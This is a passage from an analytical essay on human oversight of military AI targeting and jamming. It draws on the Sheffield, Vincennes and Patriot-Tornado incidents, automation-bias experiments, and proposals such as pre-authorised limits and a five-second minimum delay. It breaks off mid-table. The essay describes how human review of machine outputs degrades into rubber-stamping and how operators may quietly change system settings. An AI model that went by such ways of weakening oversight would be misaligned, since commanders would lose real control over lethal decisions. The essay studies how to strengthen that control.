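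The government has committed £1.8 billion to a "Digital Targeting Web" across the armed forces, according to a July 2026 answer published by UK Parliament. It expects ASGARD and a related group, Taskforce RAID, to speed up decisions and improve targeting. A faster link from sensor to gun will only speed up decisions if the coordinates arrive without any indication of how uncertain the sensor data is. Members of Parliament could ask whether an officer using ASGARD DECIDE sees the age, source and confidence of each intercept behind a target, which the ministry can answer without revealing secrets.

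### Approval without control

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives heard witnesses on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She also said that AI in Ukraine had cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes.

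In the example of the missile radar at the edge of the town, an officer who sees only a name, coordinates and a priority can spend an hour on the decision and still not discover the 53%. The officer's approval still has some value, because the officer may know that a friendly patrol has entered the town or that the commander no longer wants to attack there. But approval doesn't check the identification unless the officer can see the evidence for it and has the authority to send the target back.

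Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the commission that faster targeting can make it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, proposed focusing less on how autonomous a system is and more on whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions. These questions apply well to intercepted signals, because a small change in the input, such as a few missed pulses, can produce a different label.

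Oliverio's report of the hearing presents the witnesses' argument but no measurements of how often officers approve bad targets. Chapa's last question is the easiest to act on. To find out why a radar was on a target list, an investigator would need the original recording, the version of the threat library, the confidence score, every report that used the intercept, and what the approving officer saw. A headquarters has to save these before the strike, because the software, the library and the display may have changed by the time anyone asks.

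## How people review machine outputs under time pressure

A staff officer with an hour can ask for the recording behind a target, but a ship's captain or a missile crew may have only a minute, and usually hears a colleague's summary of what the equipment shows. The outcomes of three engagements, in 1982, 1988 and 2003, depended on identifying an aircraft or missile electronically under that kind of pressure. None of the systems used machine learning, but like someone reviewing a classifier today, the crews had to decide whether to believe an output before time ran out. One crew failed to act on a correct warning, and the other two fired at aircraft that were no threat.

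### HMS Sheffield: a correct warning ignored

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine Super Étendard aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at a British task force. One hit the destroyer HMS Sheffield, killing 20 crew members and injuring 26, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Peace and the Royal Navy*.

Cobain (2017) reported in the Guardian on the board of inquiry's declassified findings, which show how the warning failed to get through. Before the attack, the air defence officer and his assistant had both left the operations room. A transmission to another vessel had blanked out the equipment on Sheffield that could have detected the aircraft. HMS Glasgow, a nearby destroyer, then spotted them, but the warfare officer on duty in Sheffield's operations room didn't react. The air defence officer came back when called, but didn't believe the aircraft could reach the ship. When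 officers on the bridge saw the missiles, they were "mesmerised", and nobody warned the rest of the crew.

Earlier false alarms probably made the warning easier to dismiss, though the evidence for this is thinner than for the rest of the story. A contributor to the online discussion *HMS Sheffield -Declassified Report*, citing the memoir of Admiral Woodward, the task group's commander, says there had been several false alarms that day. The officer coordinating the group's air defence was therefore reluctant to use up chaff, clouds of metallic fibres that confuse a missile's radar.

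But better alarms alone might not have saved the ship. Officers will dismiss even a reliable warning if they think the aircraft are out of range, and they can't respond if they aren't in the room. The board found that quick and correct reactions might have frustrated the attack. Firing chaff was worthwhile even if the warning was probably false, because wasted chaff would have been a minor loss compared with a destroyer.

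### USS Vincennes: the check that took a glance

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, Vincennes shot it down with about 290 people on board.

Part of the confusion concerned identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded signal to an aircraft, whose transponder replies automatically. The airliner was replying in Mode III, which civil aircraft use, while Iranian F-14 fighters had been using a code in Mode II, a military mode. The timeline comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which compared the crew's testimony with recordings from the ship's computers. Distances are in nautical miles.

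| Time (UTC) | Distance | What the equipment showed | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | An aircraft at 900 feet, just after take-off | They treated it as unidentified and assumed hostile |
| 06:50 | 40 | Mode III replies, and one brief Mode II reply | An operator announced an F-14, and warnings by radio got no answer |
| 06:51 | 28 | The aircraft was climbing | The captain told his superior he would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
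| 06:52 | 20 | It passed 10,000 feet and was sending no radar signals | The captain held his fire |
| 06:53 | 15–16 | It was still climbing | Soon afterwards, an operator began reporting that it was descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 10 | It was still climbing | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | It was at 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit it |

The Mode II reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, since atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a reply from there to the ship. The operator had set the IFF equipment to interrogate aircraft around the airport, and had to move that setting by hand as Flight 655 flew away. The label "F-14" remained even though the equipment never picked up the reply again.

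When the aircraft was 20 miles away, the captain held his fire because the ship's electronic support equipment had detected no fighter radar. This check was sensible, but it couldn't show that the aircraft was harmless, because Iran's Maverick missiles used television guidance and didn't need a radar. Over the next two minutes, the aircraft kept coming and still didn't answer the radio.

Reports then came in that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. They came mainly from one operator, whose own display showed a steady climb. Three other people supported him, but investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the display in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The large screens that the senior officers watched couldn't show altitude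 in real time.

Between 20 and 30 seconds passed from the first report of a descent to the decision to fire. Reading the altitude would have taken a few seconds, so lack of time doesn't fully explain why nobody senior did it. The captain was also directing the gun battle, with one gun out of action and the ship turning hard at 30 knots. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of an explanation unconsciously rejects or distorts data that don't fit it.

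The two senior officers who endorsed the investigation disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. The head of US Central Command thought it may have been pivotal. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that this one fact would have settled the decision. He added that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. He has a good point about the label, so a better identification system might have changed nothing unless it could positively recognise an airliner. But the aircraft's steady climb was one of the few pieces of evidence against an attack, and it was available until the end.

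Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, blames the crew's insufficient preparation for working in degraded conditions. But the investigation found the ship's training satisfactory, and the relevant display was working. The crew needed practice in stopping to check a colleague's report while several other things were going wrong.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions.

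The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. It shows what each side knew but gives no minute-by-minute record.

| Stage | The Tornado's side | The Patriot's side |
|---|---|---|
| Before the engagement | Ground crew tested the encrypted IFF, and it worked | The battery had no unencrypted IFF codes loaded, and some of its communications equipment was still in transit |
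| Return to Kuwait | The crew saw that the IFF switches were set correctly, but got no warning of a fault | The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles |
| Descent towards the base, about 23:48 UTC | The pilot followed the published speed and height procedures | The display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery, and an IFF query got no reply |
| About one minute to decide | The aircraft continued its descent | The crew fired in what they believed was self-defence |

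The encrypted IFF would have prevented the mistake, but the board concluded that it had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit didn't show. The other major problem was that the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was too broad. Its programmers had based it on many models from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, so a descending Tornado matched it.

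The crew checked the computer's label by querying the aircraft's IFF, and they took the lack of a reply as support for the label. But the computer's criteria already included the lack of an IFF reply, so the crew had counted the same evidence twice. Waiting would have been a better check and required no effort, because the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have made the computer reclassify it. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

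The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that this approach would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to the war in Iraq. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen at least once.

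Patriots fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three aircrew. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of engagements against friendly forces at 18%, or two of 11. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. A crew could therefore have had excellent reasons to trust the system against ballistic missiles but very few to trust it when it labelled something else. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it, so people misidentified friendly forces too.

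### What experiments add

Investigators in an inquiry explain one disaster, and they know the outcome before they start. In experiments, researchers can measure how often people accept a wrong machine output and compare those people with others who worked without a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports one of the largest tests of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. In the test, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

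Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew about AI and didn't assign anyone to a course, so their experiment doesn't show that a short introductory course is dangerous. The participants also came from the general public, and their decisions put no ship at risk. Still, an armed force that gives its operators an hour's briefing on a new classifier should test whether the briefing makes them better at rejecting the classifier's mistakes.

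In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed participants in a simulated drone mission a series of images, each for less than a second, and asked them to decide whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, which made them much less accurate than they had been on their own. Because the advice was random, this is strong evidence that people can defer to a machine without good reason. The effect is probably smaller for trained crews, who should be surer of what they saw.

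Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) studied both kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. Those without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events, compared with only 59% for those whose highly reliable aid failed to mention the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, most students followed it, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. The first error resembles the Sheffield case, where the crew got no alarm from their own equipment, and the second resembles the Tornado shootdown, where the Patriot crew got a false one.

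More time and some expertise don't remove the problem. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians with AI training had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with a language model's advice. That is about twelve minutes a case, far longer than any missile crew gets. Physicians whose advice contained no errors scored about 85%, while those whose advice was deliberately wrong in three of the six cases scored about 73%. Medical diagnosis is a different job from identifying radars, but unlike most of the others, this trial tested professionals on work they know.

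### Why reviewers stop checking

The most understandable reason people check less is a system's good record. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who approves everything is right just as often, and careful checking looks like wasted effort on most days. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that people question a system less as it proves fast and consistent. They offer no data, but older experiments support them. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had participants monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks. Participants noticed its failures much less often when its reliability had stayed constant than when it had varied, which suggests that occasional visible failures keep people checking.

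In the same experiment, participants caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however steady the automation had been. An officer who can catch a classifier's errors at a quiet desk may therefore miss them while also running a radio net. The captain of Vincennes had a gun battle, a helicopter under fire and two other ships to think about. Testing reviewers with no other tasks will overstate how well they perform in combat.

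People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even when they are looking for them. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, partly because people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. This implies that as a classifier improves and its errors become rarer, the person reviewing its outputs gets worse at spotting them.

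False-alarm fatigue has the opposite effect, making people reject outputs they should accept. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. This strategy can be disastrous, even though it looks reasonable. In the earlier example, where 9% of the detector's alarms were real, a crew that responded to 9% of alarms would ignore about 91 of every 100 real threats, even if responding meant only releasing a decoy.

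The fear of blame for delay is harder to measure. From the three inquiries, a crew might conclude that it is more likely to be blamed for failing to respond than for firing by mistake. The Sheffield board found two officers negligent for failing to respond. After Vincennes, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs found no culpable conduct on board, and the covering memorandum to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) withdrew the one administrative censure that Central Command had proposed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures.

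Each of those judgements may have been fair, but together they would teach an officer that firing too soon is easier to defend than firing too late. US captains in the Gulf had a recent reminder of the danger of waiting in May 1987, when an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake. Commanders then received revised rules stressing that they didn't have to wait for someone to shoot first. A commander who wants reviewers to use the time they have must therefore defend those who waited for good reasons and turned out to be wrong.

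### The case against human approval

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, go further. In an essay for the college's online journal, they argue that human approval can make a fast system perform worse than it would with no approval at all. They accept, for the sake of argument, that people have decision-making abilities machines lack. Their objection concerns what happens to those abilities when the machine sets the pace.

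The argument is that more sensors, autonomous weapons and connections between them produce more decisions, each with a shorter deadline. People can't speed up to match, so a queue forms, and decisions in it go out of date while others wait for them. Reviewers then find unplanned ways to clear the queue.

Hill and Gerras describe three such improvisations. Reviewers may approve outputs in bundles, effectively leaving each item to the machine. They may accept recommendations without the required scrutiny. Or they may change the system's settings without permission, for example by lowering the priority of some decisions, displaying less information, or letting the AI handle more cases automatically. In each case the force can still claim to have a human in the loop, although nobody is really checking. Changing the settings is probably the most dangerous of the three in EW, because a unit that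 hides low-confidence alternatives to save time also hides them from everyone who uses its reports.

Some evidence that people defer to machine outputs comes from Israeli officers who used Lavender, an AI system that reportedly selected people in Gaza as bombing targets. One said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval. Another said there were always more targets and spoke of 36,000 waiting. Reviewing 36,000 targets at 20 seconds each would take one person 200 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

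These accounts are good evidence that approval can become a formality. They don't show that review made the results worse than no review would have, and the essay offers no measurements that show this. Lavender is also a poor example of a decision that can't wait. A ship's crew has to act before a missile arrives, but the people using Lavender chose how many targets to process each day and could have chosen fewer. The bottleneck argument is much stronger for a saturation attack, in which dozens of missiles arrive together and a crew that takes ten seconds over each will still be deciding when some of them hit.

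In the Tornado case, the crew approved the computer's classification and added almost nothing to it, as Hill and Gerras would predict. But an automatic system would have fired at the same aircraft, perhaps sooner, and delay was the one thing that would probably have saved it. In response to that war, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control of major system actions. The Army Research Laboratory's team had reached a similar view. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the team wanted effective operator control and asked how much expertise a Patriot crew needs.

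Annett and Giordano call meaningful human engagement "the decisive variable" and warn that a system can end up confirming its own assumptions if its operators stop validating it. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, argues that human verification should be mandatory for lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die. Neither article offers a solution to the queue of outputs awaiting human review. Mackiewicz supports his case with a table of failures, but it mixes AI misidentification with other problems, such as wrong coordinates in the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, so it provides little evidence of how well people catch a classifier's errors.

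Asking whether a reviewer can tell right outputs from wrong ones in the time available is more useful than asking whether a person should approve them, as both sides tend to do. Suppose a reviewer with five seconds rejects 4% of wrong identifications and 4% of correct ones. The review adds delay without improving accuracy, and Hill and Gerras are right about that task. Suppose the same reviewer with 30 seconds rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 3% of the correct ones. Then removing the reviewer would let through many errors, and the commander has to compare that harm with the effect of 25 more seconds of delay. A unit can measure both rejection rates before it goes to war.

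### What improves the odds

The British board criticised Patriot crews' training for concentrating on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms. Experiencing false alarms and other failures in training can help. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it might fail. The experiment was small and its participants weren't soldiers, but the method is easy to try. A trainer can replay a mission in which the classifier misidentifies a radar with high confidence, and let the crew discover the error from its consequences.

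The exercise should include the distractions too. After Vincennes, the head of Central Command suggested adding peak overload and stress to battle simulations to see how they affected the crew. Training also has to cover tasks that crews rarely perform. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes a US Army briefing, which said that Patriot officers had focused mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied".

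Displays can make checking a machine's advice fast enough to be practical. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) gave 30 flight instructors a neural-network aid that advised them how to handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had fewer ice-related stalls and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. The study is unusually relevant because its participants were professionals using a learned model under time pressure.

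The display helps only if the confidence score behind it is reliable. In the ORACLE radio tests, most of the confident answers were wrong once the distance changed, so a crew would have been better off without the score. It may be safer to show raw facts that bear directly on the decision, such as how many pulses support a label or whether an aircraft is climbing. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended examining whether to put the words "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens aboard Vincennes and her sister ships.

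Kreps recommends common rules for acting on confidence scores. A high score might authorise immediate action, a medium one might require human review, and a low one might require more evidence. This would prevent one allied unit from firing at once while another with the same data waits. But if the system gave a wrong output a high score, both units would fire. Crews therefore also need a rule for ignoring the score when conditions differ from those of the tests.

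Cutting the number of alerts can help more than the change in the machine's accuracy suggests. In the earlier example, requiring a second, independent sensor to agree raised the share of alarms that were real from 9% to 91%. If a crew matches its response rate to the alarms' reliability, as most participants in Bliss and colleagues' experiment did, it acts on about nine of every 100 real threats with one sensor and about 87 with two. The stricter system misses two more of every 100 threats, but the crew acts on far more of those it detects. Because the second sensor may confirm a threat too late, a navy might let the more sensitive single-sensor alerts trigger automatic decoys and show the crew only confirmed alerts.

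### Measuring what reviewers catch

A unit can test its reviewers by planting errors among real outputs and counting how many they catch. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener reacts, and then tells the screener that the image was inserted. In EW, an exercise controller could relabel a recorded weather radar signal as a missile radar, or attach yesterday's location to today's intercept.

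The unit also has to count how often reviewers reject correct outputs, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Suppose 50 of 1,000 identifications are wrong, and a reviewer catches 40 of them but also rejects 19 of the 950 correct ones. Of the 941 identifications that pass, 10 are wrong. Review has reduced the error rate from 5% to about 1%, but the unit has lost 19 correct identifications and the time the review took.

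A test with only a few planted errors gives an imprecise estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 errors has a measured rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If the reviewer catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 82% to 95%. Several reviewers can share the 100 errors if the commander only needs to know how the team performs, but not if the test is meant to decide who should sit at the console.

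The planted errors should resemble those the machine makes. An absurd label, such as a ship's radar in the middle of a desert, is easy to catch and makes the reviewer seem more accurate than they are. Planted errors should also be fairly rare in a test. If one output in ten is planted while real errors are one in 1,000, the reviewer will be more alert during the test than on an ordinary night. Frequent planted errors can be useful as practice because they make reviewers more alert. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of common targets, with immediate feedback, helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards.

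Kreps proposes feeding identical inputs to several units and comparing their responses, which would add another measure. If five units receive the same false missile radar and all approve it, they probably share a weakness in training or equipment. If only one does, the problem is more likely to be local. The controller has to prevent anyone from acting on a planted output, either by using exercises or by using a system that reveals the plant and removes it before it can reach a weapon or another headquarters.

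The test is most useful when repeated at different time limits and workloads. For example, a team might catch 80% of planted errors in two minutes, 50% in 30 seconds, and no more than chance in five seconds. The commander then knows that asking this team for a five-second approval is pointless, and can slow the flow of outputs, add a second reviewer, or settle the decision in advance by authorising limits.

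## Arrangements for human oversight

A team that can't tell right outputs from wrong ones in five seconds can still control what a system does, but only before or after those five seconds. The table compares six ways of dividing the work between people and the machine. Most real systems combine several.

| Arrangement | Decision window it suits | Delay before acting | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
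| A person approves each action | Minutes or longer | Reading the evidence, waiting in the queue, and the link to the reviewer | Reviewers approve without checking |
| The system acts unless a person vetoes it | Seconds to minutes | None, or a short countdown | Nobody is watching, or the stop order doesn't arrive |
| The system acts within pre-authorised limits | Any, including milliseconds | None in the mission, but hours of planning | The situation no longer matches the limits |
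| The system makes a reversible response while a person checks | Seconds to minutes | Almost none | The response has permanent effects, or nobody finishes the check |
| People decide mainly at the design and planning stage | Any | None in the mission, but months beforehand | The designers didn't foresee the situation |
| People review the logs afterwards | Any, if similar decisions will recur | None | The review comes too late for the first mistake, or the records are missing |

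### Approval and veto

The Cipher Brief article that argued from an opponent's speed also says that human approval adds little protection unless the reviewer redoes the system's work, which gives up much of the speed that justified buying it. This slightly overstates the problem, because some checks are much quicker than the work they check. Software may process millions of pulses to locate a radar, but an officer can see at a glance that the location is inside a friendly airbase. The article accepts that reviewers catch obvious errors of this kind. But they can't confirm the reasoning behind a plausible target that quickly.

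Approval can also fail because operators don't know which of their actions counts as approving. After the Tornado shootdown in the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army had Patriot crews keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate extra step. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, a tactical director in the war's second friendly-fire incident ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, and the system engaged automatically. The director either didn't know it would or had forgotten. A control used only for firing would avoid this mistake.

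Under a veto arrangement, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Some systems announce an action and count down before taking it, while others act at once and provide a stop button. Both kinds proceed unless the person intervenes, and an adaptive jammer may have gone through several techniques by the time it receives the stop order.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Performing Electronic Attack in the U.S. & Canada for Tests, Training* (2011) allows people outside the jamming crew to stop jamming during exercises. An authorised spectrum user who sees a danger to aircraft can broadcast "cease buzzer" directly to the crew, who must stop immediately. Jamming aircraft must monitor an emergency frequency throughout. For less urgent interference, the user asks the controlling agency to stop the jamming on a particular band for a particular time, such as five minutes.

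One arrangement lets the people affected by electronic interference order it stopped, and they are likely to notice it first. This would be harder to use in a war, because an opponent could jam the stop order or send false ones. Requiring a code would prevent most false orders, but it would add a few seconds, and a civilian pilot wouldn't have the code.

### Limits set in advance

US forces already have a framework for jamming within limits. In their 2020 spectrum doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe rules that can restrict transmissions by area, time, frequency, power and waveform. A commander also needs specific authority to order jamming to start or stop. Senior commanders should delegate that authority to the lowest level that understands the local spectrum, has positive control of the jammer, and can monitor and correct its transmissions.

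These conditions are a good test for an adaptive jammer. A captain whose display shows only "jamming active" can't monitor the transmissions, so the authority should stay at a higher level until the display makes monitoring possible.

The doctrine also requires a list of frequencies that need special care. Friendly forces must never deliberately jam "taboo" frequencies, such as international distress channels. "Protected" frequencies carry friendly traffic for a particular operation and period. "Guarded" frequencies are enemy frequencies that friendly forces are listening to, so a commander has to weigh the benefit of jamming them against the intelligence that would be lost. Software can enforce a list like this within microseconds, without any information about why each frequency is on it.

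A jammer's list of protected frequencies can be out of date. If a friendly unit moves to a new frequency at 12:00 and the jammer receives the change at 14:00, the jammer may block the unit for two hours while staying within every limit. Limits on individual jammers can also fail to cover their combined effect. Ten jammers that each stay within their permitted power can together deliver ten times as much power to a friendly receiver as one would, so the commander needs a limit for the group as well.

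### Responding while the check continues

Earlier examples showed why a response that someone can quickly reverse needs less evidence to start. Having an officer check the identification after jamming starts has a further weakness, because the emitter may switch off or change its signal and leave the officer nothing to examine. Recording the signal for one or two seconds before transmitting would help, if the threat allows it.

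The crew may also drop the check once the emitter goes silent, because the problem seems to have gone away and other work is waiting. Someone should have to close each case with a conclusion, even if it is only "not identified".

### Checking between missions

People have much more time once the aircraft has landed. Courtat and colleagues describe a typical case in which the AI has recognised known signals and separated unfamiliar ones into new groups. Before the next mission, operators validate these groups and label them if they can, and engineers add them to the training data. Engineers can then retrain a small part of the model quickly and automatically if the system was designed for this.

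Human review takes operators' time. If a flight brings back 40 unknown signals and each takes 15 minutes to study, one operator needs ten hours. If the aircraft leaves again in four hours, the operator can study only 16 and should choose those most likely to matter on the next route. The others should stay "unknown", because a hurried label can do more harm than no label. The model learns from the hurried label, and later identifications then seem to confirm it.

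The software can also influence the person checking it. If the display suggests that a new signal resembles a particular radar, a tired operator may accept the suggestion, and the model's guess is then fed back to the model as a validated fact. Asking operators to record their own description before they see any suggestion would reduce this risk. Courtat and colleagues add that retraining might happen during a mission. This would remove the human check unless an operator on board had time to perform it.

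Reviewing logs is similar but examines what the system did. It does not slow the engagement, and it is often the only way a person can examine decisions made in milliseconds. Reviewers need a large enough sample. If they examine 50 of 5,000 jamming actions and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 6%, or 300 mistakes. They also need recordings from periods without alarms, because a system that records only when it raises an alarm has no record of the threats it missed.

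Near misses are especially useful because they reveal faults before anyone is hurt. A US Senate committee has approved a bill that would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### A minimum of five seconds

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. The rule, described in the group's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, would cover decisions about people and platforms, such as ships and vehicles. It would exclude systems that intercept incoming munitions, including vehicle defences that react to a rocket in milliseconds. Operational commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it,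 but Congress would have to be notified.

The rule would therefore cover an automatic strike on a radar that software had located from its signals, but not decoys and jamming that protect a ship from a missile.

The group bases the five-second figure mainly on studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds couldn't build even minimal awareness of the situation, and extra time kept helping until about seven. For an upper bound, the group cites research in which position updates that arrived about ten seconds late made combat identification worse. Neither comparison fits very well. A driver looks at a familiar kind of scene, while an officer has to judge whether a label is wrong. The harm from old information also differs from the harm of thinking for ten seconds in front of a live display. Five seconds is a reasonable guess, but nobody has shown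 that it is long enough to check a classifier.

The group itself provides the best argument that five seconds is too short. It says that when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, operators can't process a recommendation and override it, so manual and automatic modes become practically the same. The group responds that time is only a precondition, and that operators also need training, good displays, and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

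It also says that the Patriot operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds. The British board of inquiry put the time at about a minute. If the board is right, the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired. This supports the group's point that time alone isn't enough, but it makes the incident weaker evidence for a minimum measured in seconds.

A five-second minimum delay for each engagement doesn't guarantee five seconds of attention. If 20 recommendations arrive together and their delays run in parallel, one officer reviewing them all has an average of a quarter of a second for each. To protect judgement, a law would have to base the minimum on the time the reviewer has for each recommendation.

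Other critics would say that five seconds is too long in combat because an opponent without such a rule could act sooner. The group replies that crews of the Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system already have a few seconds to intervene, and that slow data links often cause delays anyway. This answers most of the objection, and five seconds is about 1% of the eight-minute artillery process described earlier. Sudden close-range encounters are harder, because two ships or vehicles can each destroy the other and the first to fire probably wins. Those cases would need waivers, and if commanders issued one before every patrol, waivers would become the norm. The notices to Congress would at least show how often that happened.

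The proposal's most useful feature is that anyone who wants to remove the human decision has to justify doing so. The exact length of the delay matters less, and a force could base it on how long its reviewers need to do better than chance. By June, the group had gone beyond a delay and asked Congress, in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), to require that a human operator make the decision when AI is involved in lethal force.

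### Moving judgement upstream

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, thinks the last few seconds are the wrong place to look for safety. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he gives the example of soldiers who know that a threat may involve a white van but have little other information. They must rely on cues such as how a van moves and whether it is near a known threat. Santoro argues that engineers can put those cues into a model if they are systematic enough to guide a soldier, and that if they aren't, a frightened and tired soldier's intuition is a poor basis for killing someone.

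Any rule will either miss some real threats or harm some innocent people, and Santoro wants commanders to choose the balance beforehand. He is right, because a captain shouldn't have to weigh those harms while a missile is approaching. In his scheme, operators stop second-guessing individual outputs and watch for signs that the whole system is drifting from its expected behaviour.

*Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton, reaches a similar conclusion. Wesley is a retired US Army general, and Poynton heads a defence technology company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. In their example, a commander authorises a system to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour, within a set area and above a set confidence level, with abort procedures and a complete record. They would require more direct human review where a system selects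 people as targets or operates in a populated area.

Wesley and Poynton also repeat a comparison by another retired general, John Murray. A tank gunner could qualify by recognising 80% of vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. However, the figures come from different tests, and the ORACLE radio experiment showed how far accuracy can fall when conditions change.

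People making decisions before a mission also need information about an AI system's limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that, before the government awards a contract for any military AI system, there be a document listing the system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. For a signal classifier, the document might list automatic jamming as unsuitable in regions where nobody has tested the classifier against civil radars. A commander could then see when a mission plan would use the classifier in untested conditions.

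The main argument against moving human judgement to the planning stage is that planners can't foresee everything. Santoro answers that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a single operator under pressure is unlikely to do better. But his rejection of last-second overrides assumes that the operator has no more information than the system. A ship's officer may have just heard by radio that a hospital ship is entering the area, and the jammer may have no way to receive that information. And if the person and the machine are both unreliable, the machine could hold fire, turn the ship away or release a decoy rather than proceed. Santoro's approach could include such a rule, but the system would have to recognise that the situation was new, which classifiers often fail to do.

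Monitoring for drift works best when a system makes many decisions. Suppose a jammer normally chooses the wrong technique in 1% of cases and the rate rises to 3%. Over 1,000 choices, the monitor would find about 30 errors instead of the expected 10, which is clear evidence of a problem. A ship that fires three missiles in an entire war provides too few cases to reveal such a change, and the first sign of drift may be a destroyed airliner. Upstream judgement with monitoring therefore suits jamming much better than missile fire.

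### A ship's jammer with written limits

Suppose a frigate is escorting merchant ships through a busy strait. Its jammer protects it from radar-guided missiles, and the group commander has delegated jamming authority to the captain. Before the patrol, the captain signs the following order. All the values are invented.

| Limit | What the jammer may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Emitter type | Jam the radars of three named missile types, if the classifier and the conventional chain agree |
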